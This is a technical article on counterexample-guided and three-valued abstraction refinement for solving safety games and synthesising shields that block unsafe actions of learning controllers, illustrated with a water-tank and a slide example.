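# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for safety games and shield synthesis

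## Safety games, shields and why abstraction makes them cautious

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement analyses systems that have too many states to examine one by one. A program builds a simplified model, in which an abstract state stands for many real ones, and looks for faults there. When it finds a fault, it checks whether the fault could occur in the real system. If not, it refines the model where the false fault arose and starts again. The method comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extended it to games, where one player controls a system and the other represents everything the controller cannot choose, such as the other traffic on a road.

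One reason to solve safety games is to build shields. A shield is a program that monitors a controller and blocks its unsafe actions. The controller is often software that learns by trial and error, which will sooner or later try something dangerous. Finding the unsafe actions requires solving a game, and for most systems of realistic size that game must be simplified. The simplification is cautious, so the shield blocks every unsafe action but also some harmless ones. Refining the simplified game lets the shield stop blocking those harmless actions.

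### The game and its solution

Controlling a small water tank is an example of such a game. The tank's level is a whole number. Levels 1 to 9 are safe, but the tank is dry at 0 and overflows at 10 or more. In each round, the controller chooses "on", which adds 2 units of water, or "off", which adds none, and then the environment removes 0 or 1 units. So choosing "on" at level 4 leads to level 5 or 6, depending on the environment's move.

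A safety game has a set of states, some of them safe, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state, the controller's action and the environment's reply. The controller wins a play if the play never leaves the safe states. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move. A controller's strategy wins from a state if following it from there keeps the play safe, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy.

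The environment need not actually be hostile, since people draw water when they want it. A controller that stays safe under the worst possible sequence of draws also stays safe under every other sequence, so nobody has to know how likely each one is.

A safe state can lie outside the winning region. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. At some positions the car is still on the road, and so in a safe state, but can no longer stop in time.

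The tool for finding the lost states is the controllable predecessor. For a set Y of states, CPre(Y) contains every state in which the controller has some action such that all of the environment's replies lead into Y. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) uses this operation to solve safety games by iteration. With F for the set of safe states, the computation is

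Y₀ = F,  Yₙ₊₁ = F ∩ CPre(Yₙ).

Each step removes the states from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in the current set. The sets only shrink, so in a finite game they eventually stop changing, and the final set is the winning region W. No winning state is ever removed, because the environment can force a violation within n rounds from any state removed at step n. The remaining states are all winning, because from each of them the controller has an action that keeps the play among them, and it can do this in every round. The controller therefore needs no memory and can choose each action from the current state alone. W is the greatest fixed point of this operation, the largest set that it leaves unchanged.

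For the tank, the computation ends at once because all nine safe levels are winning. At level 1 the controller can choose "on" and reach 2 or 3, and at every other safe level it can choose "off" and lose at most one unit. If the tank has no pump, "off" is the only action, and the computation removes one level at each step. Level 1 is removed first, because the environment can drain it to 0. Level 2 is removed next, because it can fall to 1, and so on up the tank. No levels are left after nine steps, which is also the number of rounds the environment needs to empty a tank that starts at 9.

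From every state in a safety game, exactly one of the two players can win. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves this by growing the set of states from which the attacker can force a visit to a target. The set stops growing after at most as many stages as there are states, and the other player wins from every state outside it. So whenever the controller cannot win from a state, the environment has a strategy that defeats it there, and a program can write that strategy down and inspect it. According to *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021), the time needed to solve the game grows linearly with the number of edges, or moves, in the game.

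### From the winning region to a shield

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate logic for keeping traffic moving, and proving all of it correct may be infeasible. But the two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield is a small component attached to the controller's output that can enforce these rules by changing forbidden outputs and passing on all others. The combined system must always satisfy the rules, and the shield must change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

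Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner) tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Their shield is derived from the winning region W. In each state it permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the play in W. Any other action could let the environment force a violation. As long as the learner takes only permitted actions, the play stays safe forever, however the learner chooses among them.

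With nine levels and two actions, the tank has 18 state-action pairs. Three are unsafe: "off" at level 1, which can lead to 0, and "on" at levels 8 and 9, which can lead to 10 or 11. The shield permits the other 15, the most any shield can permit while guaranteeing safety.

The tank example in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues requires looking further ahead. The tank holds up to 100 litres, the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, and whenever the valve opens or closes it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the valve from opening above level 93, while the tank still has room. The game for this tank has 602 states.

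A shield can stand in either of two places:

- **Before the learner.** The shield removes the unsafe actions and the learner picks from what is left. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. From the learner's point of view the world simply has fewer actions in it, but the learning algorithm must be able to handle a list of actions that changes from state to state.
- **After the learner.** The learner picks freely, and the shield replaces the choice with a safe one if the choice is unsafe. This is post-posed shielding. It works even on a finished controller that no longer learns and has no idea that a shield exists.

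With the second placement, the designer must decide what reward the learner receives for an action that the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or assigning it the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second option, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it receives no penalty for them. A penalty discourages these proposals but doesn't guarantee that they stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training ends.

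Shields are still uncommon in practical reinforcement learning in 2026. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to missing software and the work of modelling the environment. They offer a Python library that passes the shield to standard training code as a mask over the actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do without a full model and learn from experience how likely a course of action is to stay safe. Their method cuts violations sharply in their tests but does not rule them out.

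### What a simplified game keeps and what it loses

Solving a finite safety game takes time linear in its size, but the number of states can be too large for this to be practical. Ten tanks with ten levels each have ten billion joint states, and a tank with a continuous level has infinitely many. So the shield's designer merges states into blocks and solves a game on the blocks.

The merging must be sound, meaning that a win for the controller in the simplified game guarantees a win in the real one. The principle, which Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues (2000) state in *Abstract interpretation of game properties*, is to weaken the controller and strengthen the environment. If the controller wins at this disadvantage, it can also win the real game. Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008), a seminar paper on the 2003 algorithm, gives the rule for individual moves. In a block of controller states, the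 controller keeps only the moves available in every concrete state of the block. In a block of environment states, the environment gets every move available in at least one concrete state of the block.

Suppose a float switch disables the tank's pump at levels 8 and 9, and one block contains levels 5 to 9. The controller then loses "on" in the whole block, although turning the pump on would do no harm at 5, 6 or 7. In the original tank, without the float switch, both actions are available at every level, so this half of the rule removes no actions. All the loss comes from the environment's side, because the environment in effect chooses again in every round which level inside the block the tank is at.

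With all nine safe levels in one block, that power lets the environment win the simplified game in one round. If the controller chooses "on", the environment picks level 9 and the tank overflows. If the controller chooses "off", the environment picks level 1 and the tank runs dry. A shield built from this game would have no safe action to offer, even though the real controller can win from every level.

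Suppose the abstraction has two blocks, a low one with levels 1 to 4 and a high one with levels 5 to 9. From the low block, "on" is safe because it leads to a level between 2 and 6, but "off" is unsafe because the level might be 1. From the high block, "off" is safe because it leads to a level between 4 and 9, but "on" is unsafe because the level might be 9. Both blocks are therefore winning, each with one safe action.

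| Level | Exact shield permits | Two-block shield permits | Harmless pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | on, off | on | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | on, off | off | 3 |
| 8 and 9 | off | off | 0 |

The two-block shield permits 9 of the 15 safe pairs. It is safe but useless to a learner, because it allows only one action at each level. The pump must be on below 5 and off at 5 and above.

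A controller that wins the simplified game can also keep the concrete game safe, provided that no block mixes safe states with unsafe ones. To prove this, take all concrete states that lie in winning blocks. The action that wins for a block is available in each of its states. Wherever the environment can then send the play, the simplified environment could have sent it too, so the play lands in a winning block again. The controller can therefore stay inside this set forever. A winning block is thus winning in every concrete state (must-winning, for short). The converse does not hold, because the environment may win from a block only as a result of merging states. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proves the same one-way result for games that also contain chance moves.

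This limits the claim that shields interfere as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for their shield only relative to the model. For each action the shield forbids, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the action could lead to a violation. The two-block shield meets this condition but still forbids six harmless pairs, because an environment that jumps between states within a block is consistent with the two-block model. The safety guarantee is also relative to the model. If the real environment does something the model excludes, such as draining two units in a round, the guarantee no longer holds.

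### Why a single trace cannot settle a game

The obvious remedy is to split blocks, and model checking offers a way to choose which ones. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) verifies systems that have no opponent, where every possible run must satisfy the specification. Its simplified model has a step from one block to another whenever some concrete state in the first has a step into the second, so it contains all the real runs and possibly some that the system cannot produce. If the simplified model satisfies the specification, so does the real system. If not, the model checker returns a counterexample, in the simplest case a trace, which is a finite path of blocks that ends in a violation. The program then replays the trace on concrete states. It starts with the initial states in the first block, computes which of their successors lie in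 the second block, and continues along the path. If any states remain at the end, the violation is real. If the set becomes empty before the end, the trace is spurious, and the program splits the last block that it could still reach.

Clarke and colleagues' worked example has twelve states in four blocks of three, and a trace that runs through all four blocks. The replay reaches state 9 in the third block, but 9 has no step into the fourth. The simplified model had such a step only because of state 7, which is in the same block but can't be reached along the trace. Separating 9 from 7 removes the false trace. Finding the split that adds the fewest blocks is NP-hard (no efficient general algorithm is known), so they settle for a good one. The refinement loop must end in a finite system because blocks cannot shrink below one state. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers,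 which two other model checkers had failed to handle, three refinement steps exposed a previously unknown bug.

This replay gives the wrong answer in a game, as the one-block tank shows. The simplified game contains the traces "on, then overflow" and "off, then dry". Both are real on concrete levels: "on" overflows the tank at level 9, and "off" runs it dry at level 1. A program that checked traces would report a fault as genuine and stop, although the controller can keep the tank safe from every level.

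A single trace is not enough to show that the controller cannot win, because it fixes the controller's choices in advance, while the real controller can choose differently. The counterexample must be a strategy that gives the environment a good reply to each of the controller's actions. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar name this as the main difficulty in moving from verification to control. The strategy branches wherever the controller has a choice, and it is genuine only if all the branches work from the same concrete state. In the tank, the reply to "on" works at levels 8 and 9 and the reply to "off" works only at level 1, so the environment does not have both replies at any level.

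## Testing whether the environment's winning strategy is real

The 2003 algorithm of Henzinger and colleagues tests the environment's strategy as a whole. For each branch it computes the concrete states from which that branch really works, and then it checks whether any starting state works for all the branches together. The test is one step of a loop:

1. Start with a very coarse simplified game. Its blocks never mix the two players' states, safe states with unsafe ones, or starting states with others.
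2. Solve the simplified game. If the controller wins, stop, because it also wins the real game.
3. If the environment wins, write down its counterstrategy and test it. If the counterstrategy works from some concrete starting state, stop, because the controller cannot win the real game from there.
4. Otherwise the counterstrategy is spurious. Use it to split blocks, and go back to step 2.

### The counterstrategy as a tree

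If the environment can win a finite safety game, it can do so within a fixed number of rounds, whatever the controller does. A finite tree of blocks is therefore enough to record its strategy. Dahrendorf lists the conditions that such an abstract counterexample tree must meet:

- The root is a block of starting states.
- Every edge is a move that the simplified game allows.
- A controller node has a child for every action that its block offers.
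- An environment node has a child for at least one reply.
- A leaf is either a block of unsafe states or a block that offers the controller no action at all. A controller that cannot move loses.

The tree for the tank divides each round into two turns. On the controller's turn, the tank is at a level from 1 to 9. The controller chooses "on" or "off", and the tank then holds an intermediate amount, 3 to 11 units after "on" and 1 to 9 after "off". The environment draws 0 or 1 unit on its turn. The first simplified game has one block for all nine levels, one for the amounts after "on", one for the amounts after "off", one for a dry tank, and one for an overflowing tank.

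The environment wins this game in one round by drawing nothing after "on" and one unit after "off". The tree therefore has a root, two environment nodes below it, and a leaf below each of those.

### Focus: which concrete states can follow the tree

An operator called Focus goes through the tree from the leaves to the root. At each node it computes a good set r, the concrete states in the node's block from which the environment can force a violation by following the tree.

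Let B be the block at the node, and let A be the set of moves on the edges that lead down from it. For a move a in A, let G(a) be the union of the good sets of the children that a leads to. There can be several such children because one move may lead from a block into different blocks. Pre(a, X) stands for the states from which a can lead into the set X, and Avl(a) for the states in which a is available. Then:

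- at a leaf of unsafe states, r = B;
- at an environment node, r = B ∩ ⋃ Pre(a, G(a)), with the union over all a in A;
- at a controller node, r = (B ∩ ⋂ Pre(a, G(a))) \ ⋃ Avl(b), with the intersection over all a in A and the last union over all b outside A.

The counterstrategy is genuine exactly when the good set at the root is not empty. For the tank, Focus gives these sets:

| Node | Block | Good set |
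|---|---|---|
| Leaf: overflow | 10 and above | 10 and above |
| After "on", before the draw | 3 to 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Leaf: dry | 0 | 0 |
| After "off", before the draw | 1 to 9 | 1 |
| Root | 1 to 9 | empty |

"On" can lead to 10 or 11 only from levels 8 and 9, and "off" can lead to 1 only from level 1, so the root's set is empty and the counterstrategy is spurious.

The environment's branches are joined by union because the environment chooses among them. One harmful reply is enough for a state to stay in the good set, even if all the other replies are harmless. The controller's branches are joined by intersection because a single state must work for all of them. The same test as a set of constraints on the starting level x and the two draws is

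1 ≤ x ≤ 9,  x + 2 − d₁ ≥ 10,  x − d₂ ≤ 0,  with d₁ and d₂ each 0 or 1.

Both branches share the variable x because the tank has a single level when the controller chooses. Each branch has its own draw because the environment chooses the draw after the controller acts. No level x satisfies all the constraints. If the program took the union at the root, it would get {1, 8, 9} and wrongly report a genuine fault, which is the same mistake as checking traces one at a time.

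The last term in the formula for controller nodes removes states with an action outside A, which accounts for actions lost in the simplification. Suppose again that a float switch disables the pump at levels 8 and 9. The single block then offers only "off", and the environment's tree has one branch, which drains the tank from level 1. But the controller can turn the pump on at level 1, and the tree contains no reply. The last term therefore removes level 1, and the root is empty again. The same term handles a leaf where the block offers no action. It keeps only the states in which the controller has no move, and drops those that have actions, even though no action is available in every state of the block.

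### Why the verdict can be trusted

The environment can force a violation from any state in a good set. At a leaf of unsafe states, the violation has already happened. At an environment node, the state has a reply in the tree that can lead into a child's good set. At a controller node, the tree includes every action available in the concrete state, and each can lead into a child's good set. If an action has several possible outcomes, one such outcome is enough, because a winning strategy for the controller must handle all of them. The play can therefore move down the tree one step at a time, staying in good sets, until it reaches a leaf. So if the root's good set is non-empty, it gives a concrete starting state and a strategy that defeats the controller from there.

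An empty root means only that this counterstrategy is spurious. The environment may have another that works, perhaps one that takes more rounds, so the program cannot yet declare the controller the winner. It has to refine the game and solve it again.

When the controller has no choices, every controller node has one child and the tree is a single path. Focus then checks this path backwards, while the replay of Clarke and colleagues checks it forwards, and the two agree on whether the trace is real. Henzinger and colleagues therefore present their scheme as including the known refinement methods for verification.

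### Shatter: where to cut

A second operator, Shatter, turns the good sets into splits. At an environment node it cuts the block into r and B \ r. At a controller node it produces the sets

- r,
- (B \ r) ∩ Avl(b), for each action b outside A,
- (B \ r) \ Pre(a, G(a)), for each action a in A.

The second kind of set holds the states that can escape by an action the tree has no reply to. The third kind holds those that can escape by an action for which the tree's reply does not work. These sets may overlap, so the program keeps two states of a block together only if they belong to the same sets. This groups the states outside r by which actions let them escape.

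In the tank, "on" saves levels 1 to 7 and "off" saves levels 2 to 9. The new blocks are therefore {1}, which only "on" saves; {2, …, 7}, which both save; and {8, 9}, which only "off" saves. Shatter also splits the environment's blocks, separating 10 and 11 from the smaller amounts after "on", and 1 from the larger amounts after "off".

The controller now wins the refined game from every block, so the loop stops after one refinement. The controller turns the pump on at 1, leaves it off at 8 and 9, and may do either in between. A shield built on these three blocks permits all 15 safe pairs, while one built on the hand-chosen blocks, 1 to 4 and 5 to 9, permits 9.

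That result was partly luck. The environment could also have won the first game by drawing one unit after "on", because the tank still overflows if it held 11. Focus would then have kept only 11 at that node, "on" would have counted as harmful only at level 9, and the middle block would have been {2, …, 8}. Level 8 does not belong there, because turning the pump on at 8 can cause an overflow. While 8 stays in that block, the shield has to forbid "on" at the other six levels too, where it is harmless. The loop stops once it finds a winning strategy, so it will leave such a block unsplit if the controller can win without "on" there.

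In a worked example of Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm, three controller states share a block. The first must play action C, which the other two lack, the second must play A, and the third must play B. The simplified game offers only A and B, and the environment has a reply to each. Shatter finds a different saving action for each state, so it puts each in its own block.

Every spurious counterstrategy leads to at least one real split. The leaves of unsafe states lose nothing and the root loses everything, so some node in the tree must have lost states although all the nodes below it kept theirs. If it is an environment node, the simplified game allowed the reply because at least one state in the block has it. The lost states do not, so both parts of the cut are nonempty. If it is a controller node, some action saves one of the lost states. That action is missing or harmful in another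 state of the block, since otherwise the environment would not have won at that node in the simplified game. The cut therefore separates at least two states in either case, so the loop terminates on a finite game.

Both operators use only unions, intersections, differences and predecessors of sets, so they work on infinite sets that a program can represent as formulas. For example, if the tank's level can be any real number between 0 and 10 and the environment can draw any amount from 0 to 1, "on" can fail from levels of 8 or more and "off" from levels of 1 or less. The test takes as many steps as before and splits the levels at 1 and at 8.

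### What a genuine verdict covers

The loop determines whether the controller wins from all the starting states. It stops when it finds one losing starting state, which matters for shields because they require every state to be classified as winning or losing.

In the tank without a pump, "off" is the only action. If all nine levels are starting states, the first tree drains the tank in one round, Focus keeps level 1 at the root, and the program reports a genuine counterstrategy. The answer is correct, but it does not show that levels 2 to 9 are also lost.

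Now let the tank always start at 9, so that 9 has its own block and 1 to 8 share another. In the first simplified game the environment can drain the tank in one round, because the block of amounts after "off" contains 1. Focus finds that 9 units cannot become 0 in one round, and Shatter separates the amount 1 from the rest. The next tree takes two rounds and fails in the same way, so Shatter separates the amount 2. If the solver always returns a shortest tree, eight tests fail. The ninth tree is nine rounds deep and genuine. By then every level has its own block, and the simplified game is as large as the real one.

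A designer who wants a shield can run the loop from different starting states or use refinement without counterstrategies, which produces a verdict for every block in each pass. The next section covers this second method.

When the environment's winning strategy is real, it shows a designer with a fixed specification why no shield can exist. According to *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), this is the usual outcome for shields that handle numbers, and designers need to understand how the environment can violate the specification. The tree gives them a starting state and a damaging reply to each action the controller could try. They can then change the rule, or exclude the reply if the real environment could never make it.

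### What one test costs

Focus visits each node once and computes a few predecessor sets there. Its running time therefore depends mainly on the size of the tree, which can grow exponentially with depth. With two actions per round, a tree 20 rounds deep can have 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, even if the simplified game has only 50 blocks.

Most of those nodes repeat one another. The environment can win a safety game with a strategy that depends only on the current block, so every occurrence of a block in the tree can have the same subtree below it. A node's good set depends only on its block and the subtree below it, so the program can compute the set once per block and reuse it. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) therefore stores counterexamples as directed acyclic graphs, in which branches can rejoin but not form loops. Each block then needs at most one node,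 so a test on a game with 50 blocks visits at most 50 nodes.

An alternative is to encode the whole tree as one formula, like the constraints on x, d₁ and d₂ above. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) builds such a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether constraints over numbers and other data have a solution. If the constraints have no solution, the counterstrategy is spurious. *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2008) uses a similar formula for controllers that see only part of the state.

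The size of the formula depends on the shape of the counterexample. For a plan with no opponent, Chatterjee and colleagues write a formula with one copy of the state's variables for each point on the path. A tree needs a copy for each node because different branches pass through different states. The solver can use all the constraints at once, which may help it find a contradiction early, but this encoding loses the benefit of sharing subtrees.

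Shatter can enlarge the next simplified game, which has to include every block that Shatter creates. With k actions at a controller node, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of saving actions, and each combination that occurs becomes a block. The tank has two actions and produced three blocks. With ten actions, one block could split into as many as 1,024.

### When trees become graphs

A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite tree can contain all the ways the environment can cause it. Violations of other objectives have no such moment. For example, if the controller must return the tank to level 5 again and again, the environment wins by preventing this forever, so its strategy never reaches a leaf.

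Henzinger and colleagues designed their algorithm for all ω-regular objectives, the conditions on infinite plays that a finite automaton can check. Dahrendorf notes that for these objectives the counterstrategy is a finite graph instead of a finite tree. The graph contains cycles in which the environment keeps the play. Model checking has a simpler form of the same distinction, where the counterexamples that Clarke and colleagues handle are either paths or loops.

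Focus has nowhere to start on a cycle, because a cycle has no lowest node. The program can instead start with full blocks and go around the cycle repeatedly, removing states that cannot follow it, until nothing changes. For example, suppose that the tank has no pump and loses exactly one unit in every round, and that the controller's goal is for the tank to run dry eventually. In the simplified game, a step from the block {1, …, 9} can end in the same block, because 9 becomes 8, so the environment's counterstrategy is to stay there forever. The first pass removes level 1, because its next step leaves the block. The second pass removes level 2, because its next step leads to 1, and so on. After nine passes no level is left, so the counterstrategy is spurious.

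If the tank had no upper limit, each pass would still remove only one level and the passes would never end. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) cites the need for unbounded loops as one reason counterexample-guided refinement may not terminate on infinite games.

### When the environment only has to keep a value low

In work first presented in 2005, Chatterjee and colleagues extended the loop to stochastic games. These games have chance states, where the next state is random with known probabilities, and every state carries a reward. The controller's value is either the average reward per step over an endless play or a sum in which later rewards count for less. The problem is to decide whether the controller can guarantee a value of at least p, whatever the environment does.

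Their simplified game also weakens the controller by giving each block the smallest reward of any state in it. It does not merge chance states. If the controller cannot guarantee p in the simplified game, the counterexample is an environment strategy that keeps the value below p. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so the counterexample needs no memory and can be represented as a finite graph.

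The earlier test for "genuine" doesn't carry over, because a low value does not come from one violation that some state either suffers or avoids. It is an average over many branches, each with its own probability. A counterstrategy may work in some states of a block and fail in others, and then the real value lies somewhere above the simplified one. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore replace the test at the root with local checks on every block:

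- In an environment block, Focus selects the states that really have the move that the counterstrategy makes there.
- In a controller block, Focus selects the states that have a move into a block with a higher value than their own.
- A further operator, ValueFocus, selects the states whose reward equals the reward of the block. The others have a higher reward than the simplified game gives them.

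If a check separates some states of a block from the rest, the program splits the block, treats the counterstrategy as spurious and solves the game again. It accepts the counterstrategy as genuine when no check splits a block. This test is stricter than requiring a non-empty root, and it can lead to unnecessary work. For example, if p is 0.5, the simplified value is 0.15 and the real value is 0.4, then the controller cannot reach p, but the program will keep refining as long as a check can split a block.

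Their example is a game with eleven states in which the controller can guarantee an average reward of 0.7, and the target is 0.5. In the first simplified game, the controller can guarantee only 0.15. ValueFocus finds a block that mixes different rewards, and splitting it raises the value to 0.25. The environment's new counterstrategy uses a move that is available in only some states of its block, so Focus splits that block as well. The controller can now guarantee 0.6, which exceeds the target, so the loop stops without finding the true value of 0.7.

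The check on controller blocks can wrongly declare a counterstrategy genuine if one follows the procedure exactly as printed. Suppose a block holds two controller states, a and b. The controller can move from a to x or z, and from b to y or z. The states x, y and z are chance states that repeat forever, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The states a and b share only the move to z, so their block has value 0 in the simplified game, although the controller can get 1 from either state. Focus selects both states because each has a better move, so it separates nothing, and the procedure declares the counterstrategy genuine. Shatter would have caught this error, because it groups states by the action that saves them, and that action differs between a and b.

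*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) also handles chance, but in systems without an opponent. In a Markov decision process, a single decision-maker's actions have random outcomes. The program searches for an abstract state at which the real system cannot follow the counterexample. It then has to split both the state where the faulty step begins and the state the step leads to, whereas splitting the second state is usually enough in systems without probabilities.

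## Refinement with three verdicts: winning, losing and undetermined

The refinement method that Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy published in 2007 gives every block a verdict in each pass, as a shield requires, and needs no counterstrategies. It computes a lower and an upper estimate of the winning region. All concrete states in a block are winning if the block is inside the lower estimate, and losing if it is outside the upper estimate. The remaining blocks are undetermined, and the method splits one of them and computes the estimates again.

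### Two estimates of the winning region

*Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Neis, 2008), a seminar handout, describes the algorithm for safety games. The algorithm starts from a model in which no block contains both safe and unsafe states, or both initial and non-initial states.

For a set Y of blocks, let Y↓ be the set of all concrete states in those blocks. CPre(Y↓) is then the exact set of states from which the controller can force the play into Y in one round. The edge of this set may run through the middle of a block, so there are two ways to round it to whole blocks:

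- CPre⁻(Y) contains the blocks that lie entirely inside CPre(Y↓).
- CPre⁺(Y) contains the blocks that have at least one state in CPre(Y↓).

With F for the set of safe blocks, the two estimates are

Must = the largest Y with Y = F ∩ CPre⁻(Y),
May = the largest Y with Y = F ∩ CPre⁺(Y).

The program computes each one as it would in an exact game, by removing blocks from F until nothing changes.

From every concrete state in Must, the controller has an action that keeps the play in Must, so it can stay there forever. A block drops out of May only if none of its states lets the controller stay among the remaining blocks, so every state outside May is losing. A model built only to favour the environment cannot prove that a state is losing.

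De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2004), in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, worked out the theory behind such estimates. A state in an exact game has two possible verdicts, but a block in the model has three: the controller certainly wins, the environment certainly wins, or neither is certain. They also proved that making the model finer never overturns a settled verdict, so the program never has to reconsider a block that it has proved winning or losing.

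### When the loop stops and where it splits

Each pass of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute Must and May.
2. If no starting state lies in May, answer "no". The controller cannot win from any starting state.
3. If a starting block lies in Must, answer "yes". The controller wins from that block.
4. Otherwise choose an undetermined block that borders on the losing blocks, meaning that the environment can force the play from at least one of its states into a losing block in one round. Split off the states from which the environment can do this, and go back to step 1.

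A "yes" answer means that the controller wins from some starting state, whereas the loop of Henzinger and colleagues checks whether it wins from all of them. The two conditions are equivalent when there is only one starting state. A designer who wants a shield can ignore the answer and continue refining until no block is undetermined.

As long as undetermined blocks remain, step 4 finds one to split. If none of them bordered on the losing blocks, the controller could keep the play inside May from every state in May, and all these blocks would already belong to Must. The split always produces two nonempty parts. The environment can force a loss from at least one state of the block, and the controller can avoid the losing blocks from at least one other, because otherwise the block would have left May.

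The part that the program splits off is losing, and the next pass confirms it. Each split thus resolves at least one losing state that the model had left undetermined, so in a finite game the number of splits cannot exceed the number of safe states from which the controller loses.

A slide with positions 0 to 7 illustrates the loop. Only position 7, the drop at the end, is unsafe. At positions 0 to 3, the controller can choose "stay" or "advance", and "advance" moves it forward by one. Positions 4 to 6 are too steep to stop on, so both actions move it forward by one. The environment has no choices. The winning region is positions 0 to 3. The program starts with one block containing all seven safe positions.

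| Pass | Proved winning | Undetermined | Proved losing | Split off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 to 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | none | 0 to 5 | 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | none | 0 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | none | 4 to 7 | – |

In the first pass, CPre({0, …, 6}) is {0, …, 5}, because position 6 leads to 7. The block of safe positions is only partly inside this set, so it belongs to May but not to Must. The program splits off 6, and for the same reason it splits off 5 in the second pass and 4 in the third. In the fourth pass, the controller can stay put at every position of the remaining block, which proves the whole block winning at once.

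Until then the program has not proved any position winning, because a single losing position keeps its whole block out of Must. The losing verdict also moves up the slide by only one position per pass, so a steep part with a hundred positions would take a hundred splits, and on an infinite slide the loop can run forever.

Three blocks, one for positions 0 to 3, one for 4 to 6, and one for 7, would have been enough to prove 0 to 3 winning. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan prove that every state from which the controller can win a safety game has a finite model that shows it is winning, even if the game is infinite. Finding this model is hard because the obvious choice of blocks is the winning region itself, which is not yet known. The three-block model also leaves 4 to 6 undetermined. In the upper estimate, the controller can move from 4 to 5 and might then be at 4 again, so it never reaches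 the end.

If the slide starts at 0 and 0 has its own block, the first pass proves that the controller can win, because it can stay at 0. Positions 1 to 3 are still undetermined, so a shield that allowed only states proved winning would hold the controller at 0.

Software libraries pose a similar problem. Their functions are safe only when a program calls them in certain orders, and an interface describes which orders the program may use. Roy (2008), in *Interface Building for Software by Modular Three-Valued Refinement*, summarizes each function separately with three verdicts and refines the summaries until the interface is both safe and permissive, the two properties a designer also wants in a shield.

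### Why computing predecessors is more exact than storing moves

In the water tank example, using two estimates avoids splitting the block. With all nine safe levels in one block, the environment won the simplified game, so the counterexample-guided loop had to split the block into three. De Alfaro and Roy's algorithm proves the single block winning in its first pass. At every level from 1 to 9, the controller has an action that keeps the tank between 1 and 9, so CPre({1, …, 9}) is the entire block.

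The simplified game loses this information because it stores moves between blocks. A stored move must be safe at every level in the block, and neither "on" nor "off" is safe at all nine. The predecessor can use a different action at each level, such as "on" at 1 and "off" at 9.

A winning block therefore no longer comes with an action that is safe in all of its states. The shield has to read the actual level and check whether each action keeps it between 1 and 9. For the tank, this check is a simple comparison and permits all 15 safe pairs.

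Storing moves can lose precision even when the states of a block agree on the action. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan give an example with two merged states whose successors both satisfy the requirement, so each state has a good move. But the successors lie in different blocks, and a model that stores only moves from one block to another therefore contains no move that is certain to exist.

They solve this by letting a move lead to a set of blocks. The move exists if every concrete state in the starting block can reach some block in the set, and the controller can rely on it if all blocks in the set are good. They prove that this gives the most precise model possible for a given choice of blocks.

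Storing moves to sets of blocks can take a lot of space, because n blocks have 2ⁿ subsets. A program can drop every set that contains a smaller one from the same list, but many may remain. According to Neis, the counterexample-guided method uses moves to single blocks to save this space. De Alfaro and Roy don't store abstract moves. Whenever they need a predecessor, they compute it from the rules of the concrete game and round the result to blocks. This gives the precision of moves to sets without a list of sets, but each computation has to handle the concrete game, which may be large.

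Moves to sets also make checking harder in a system with no opponent, because the choice of which block in the set the play enters turns a graph search into a game that the checker has to solve. De Alfaro and colleagues show that this raises the complexity for such systems but adds at most a linear amount of work for games.

*2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) compares counterexample-guided refinement and refinement with three verdicts for verification. Both handle properties that must hold on all runs, but refinement with three verdicts also handles properties that require some run to exist. Grumberg concludes that this additional power is worth the extra effort.

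### Whether the method can need a finer model

Neis claims that de Alfaro and Roy's algorithm never produces a finer model than the counterexample-guided loop when proving a property, while the loop may produce a finer one than the algorithm. In his presentation slides, he instead claims that the algorithm never needs more refinement steps than the loop. He attributes both claims to the loss of precision in stored moves.

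That reason supports a narrower claim. If both methods use the same blocks and the controller wins the game with stored moves, then each winning block in that game has an action that keeps the play in winning blocks from every concrete state in the block. All these blocks therefore belong to Must, so the two estimates prove at least as much as the stored game, and the tank example shows that they can prove more.

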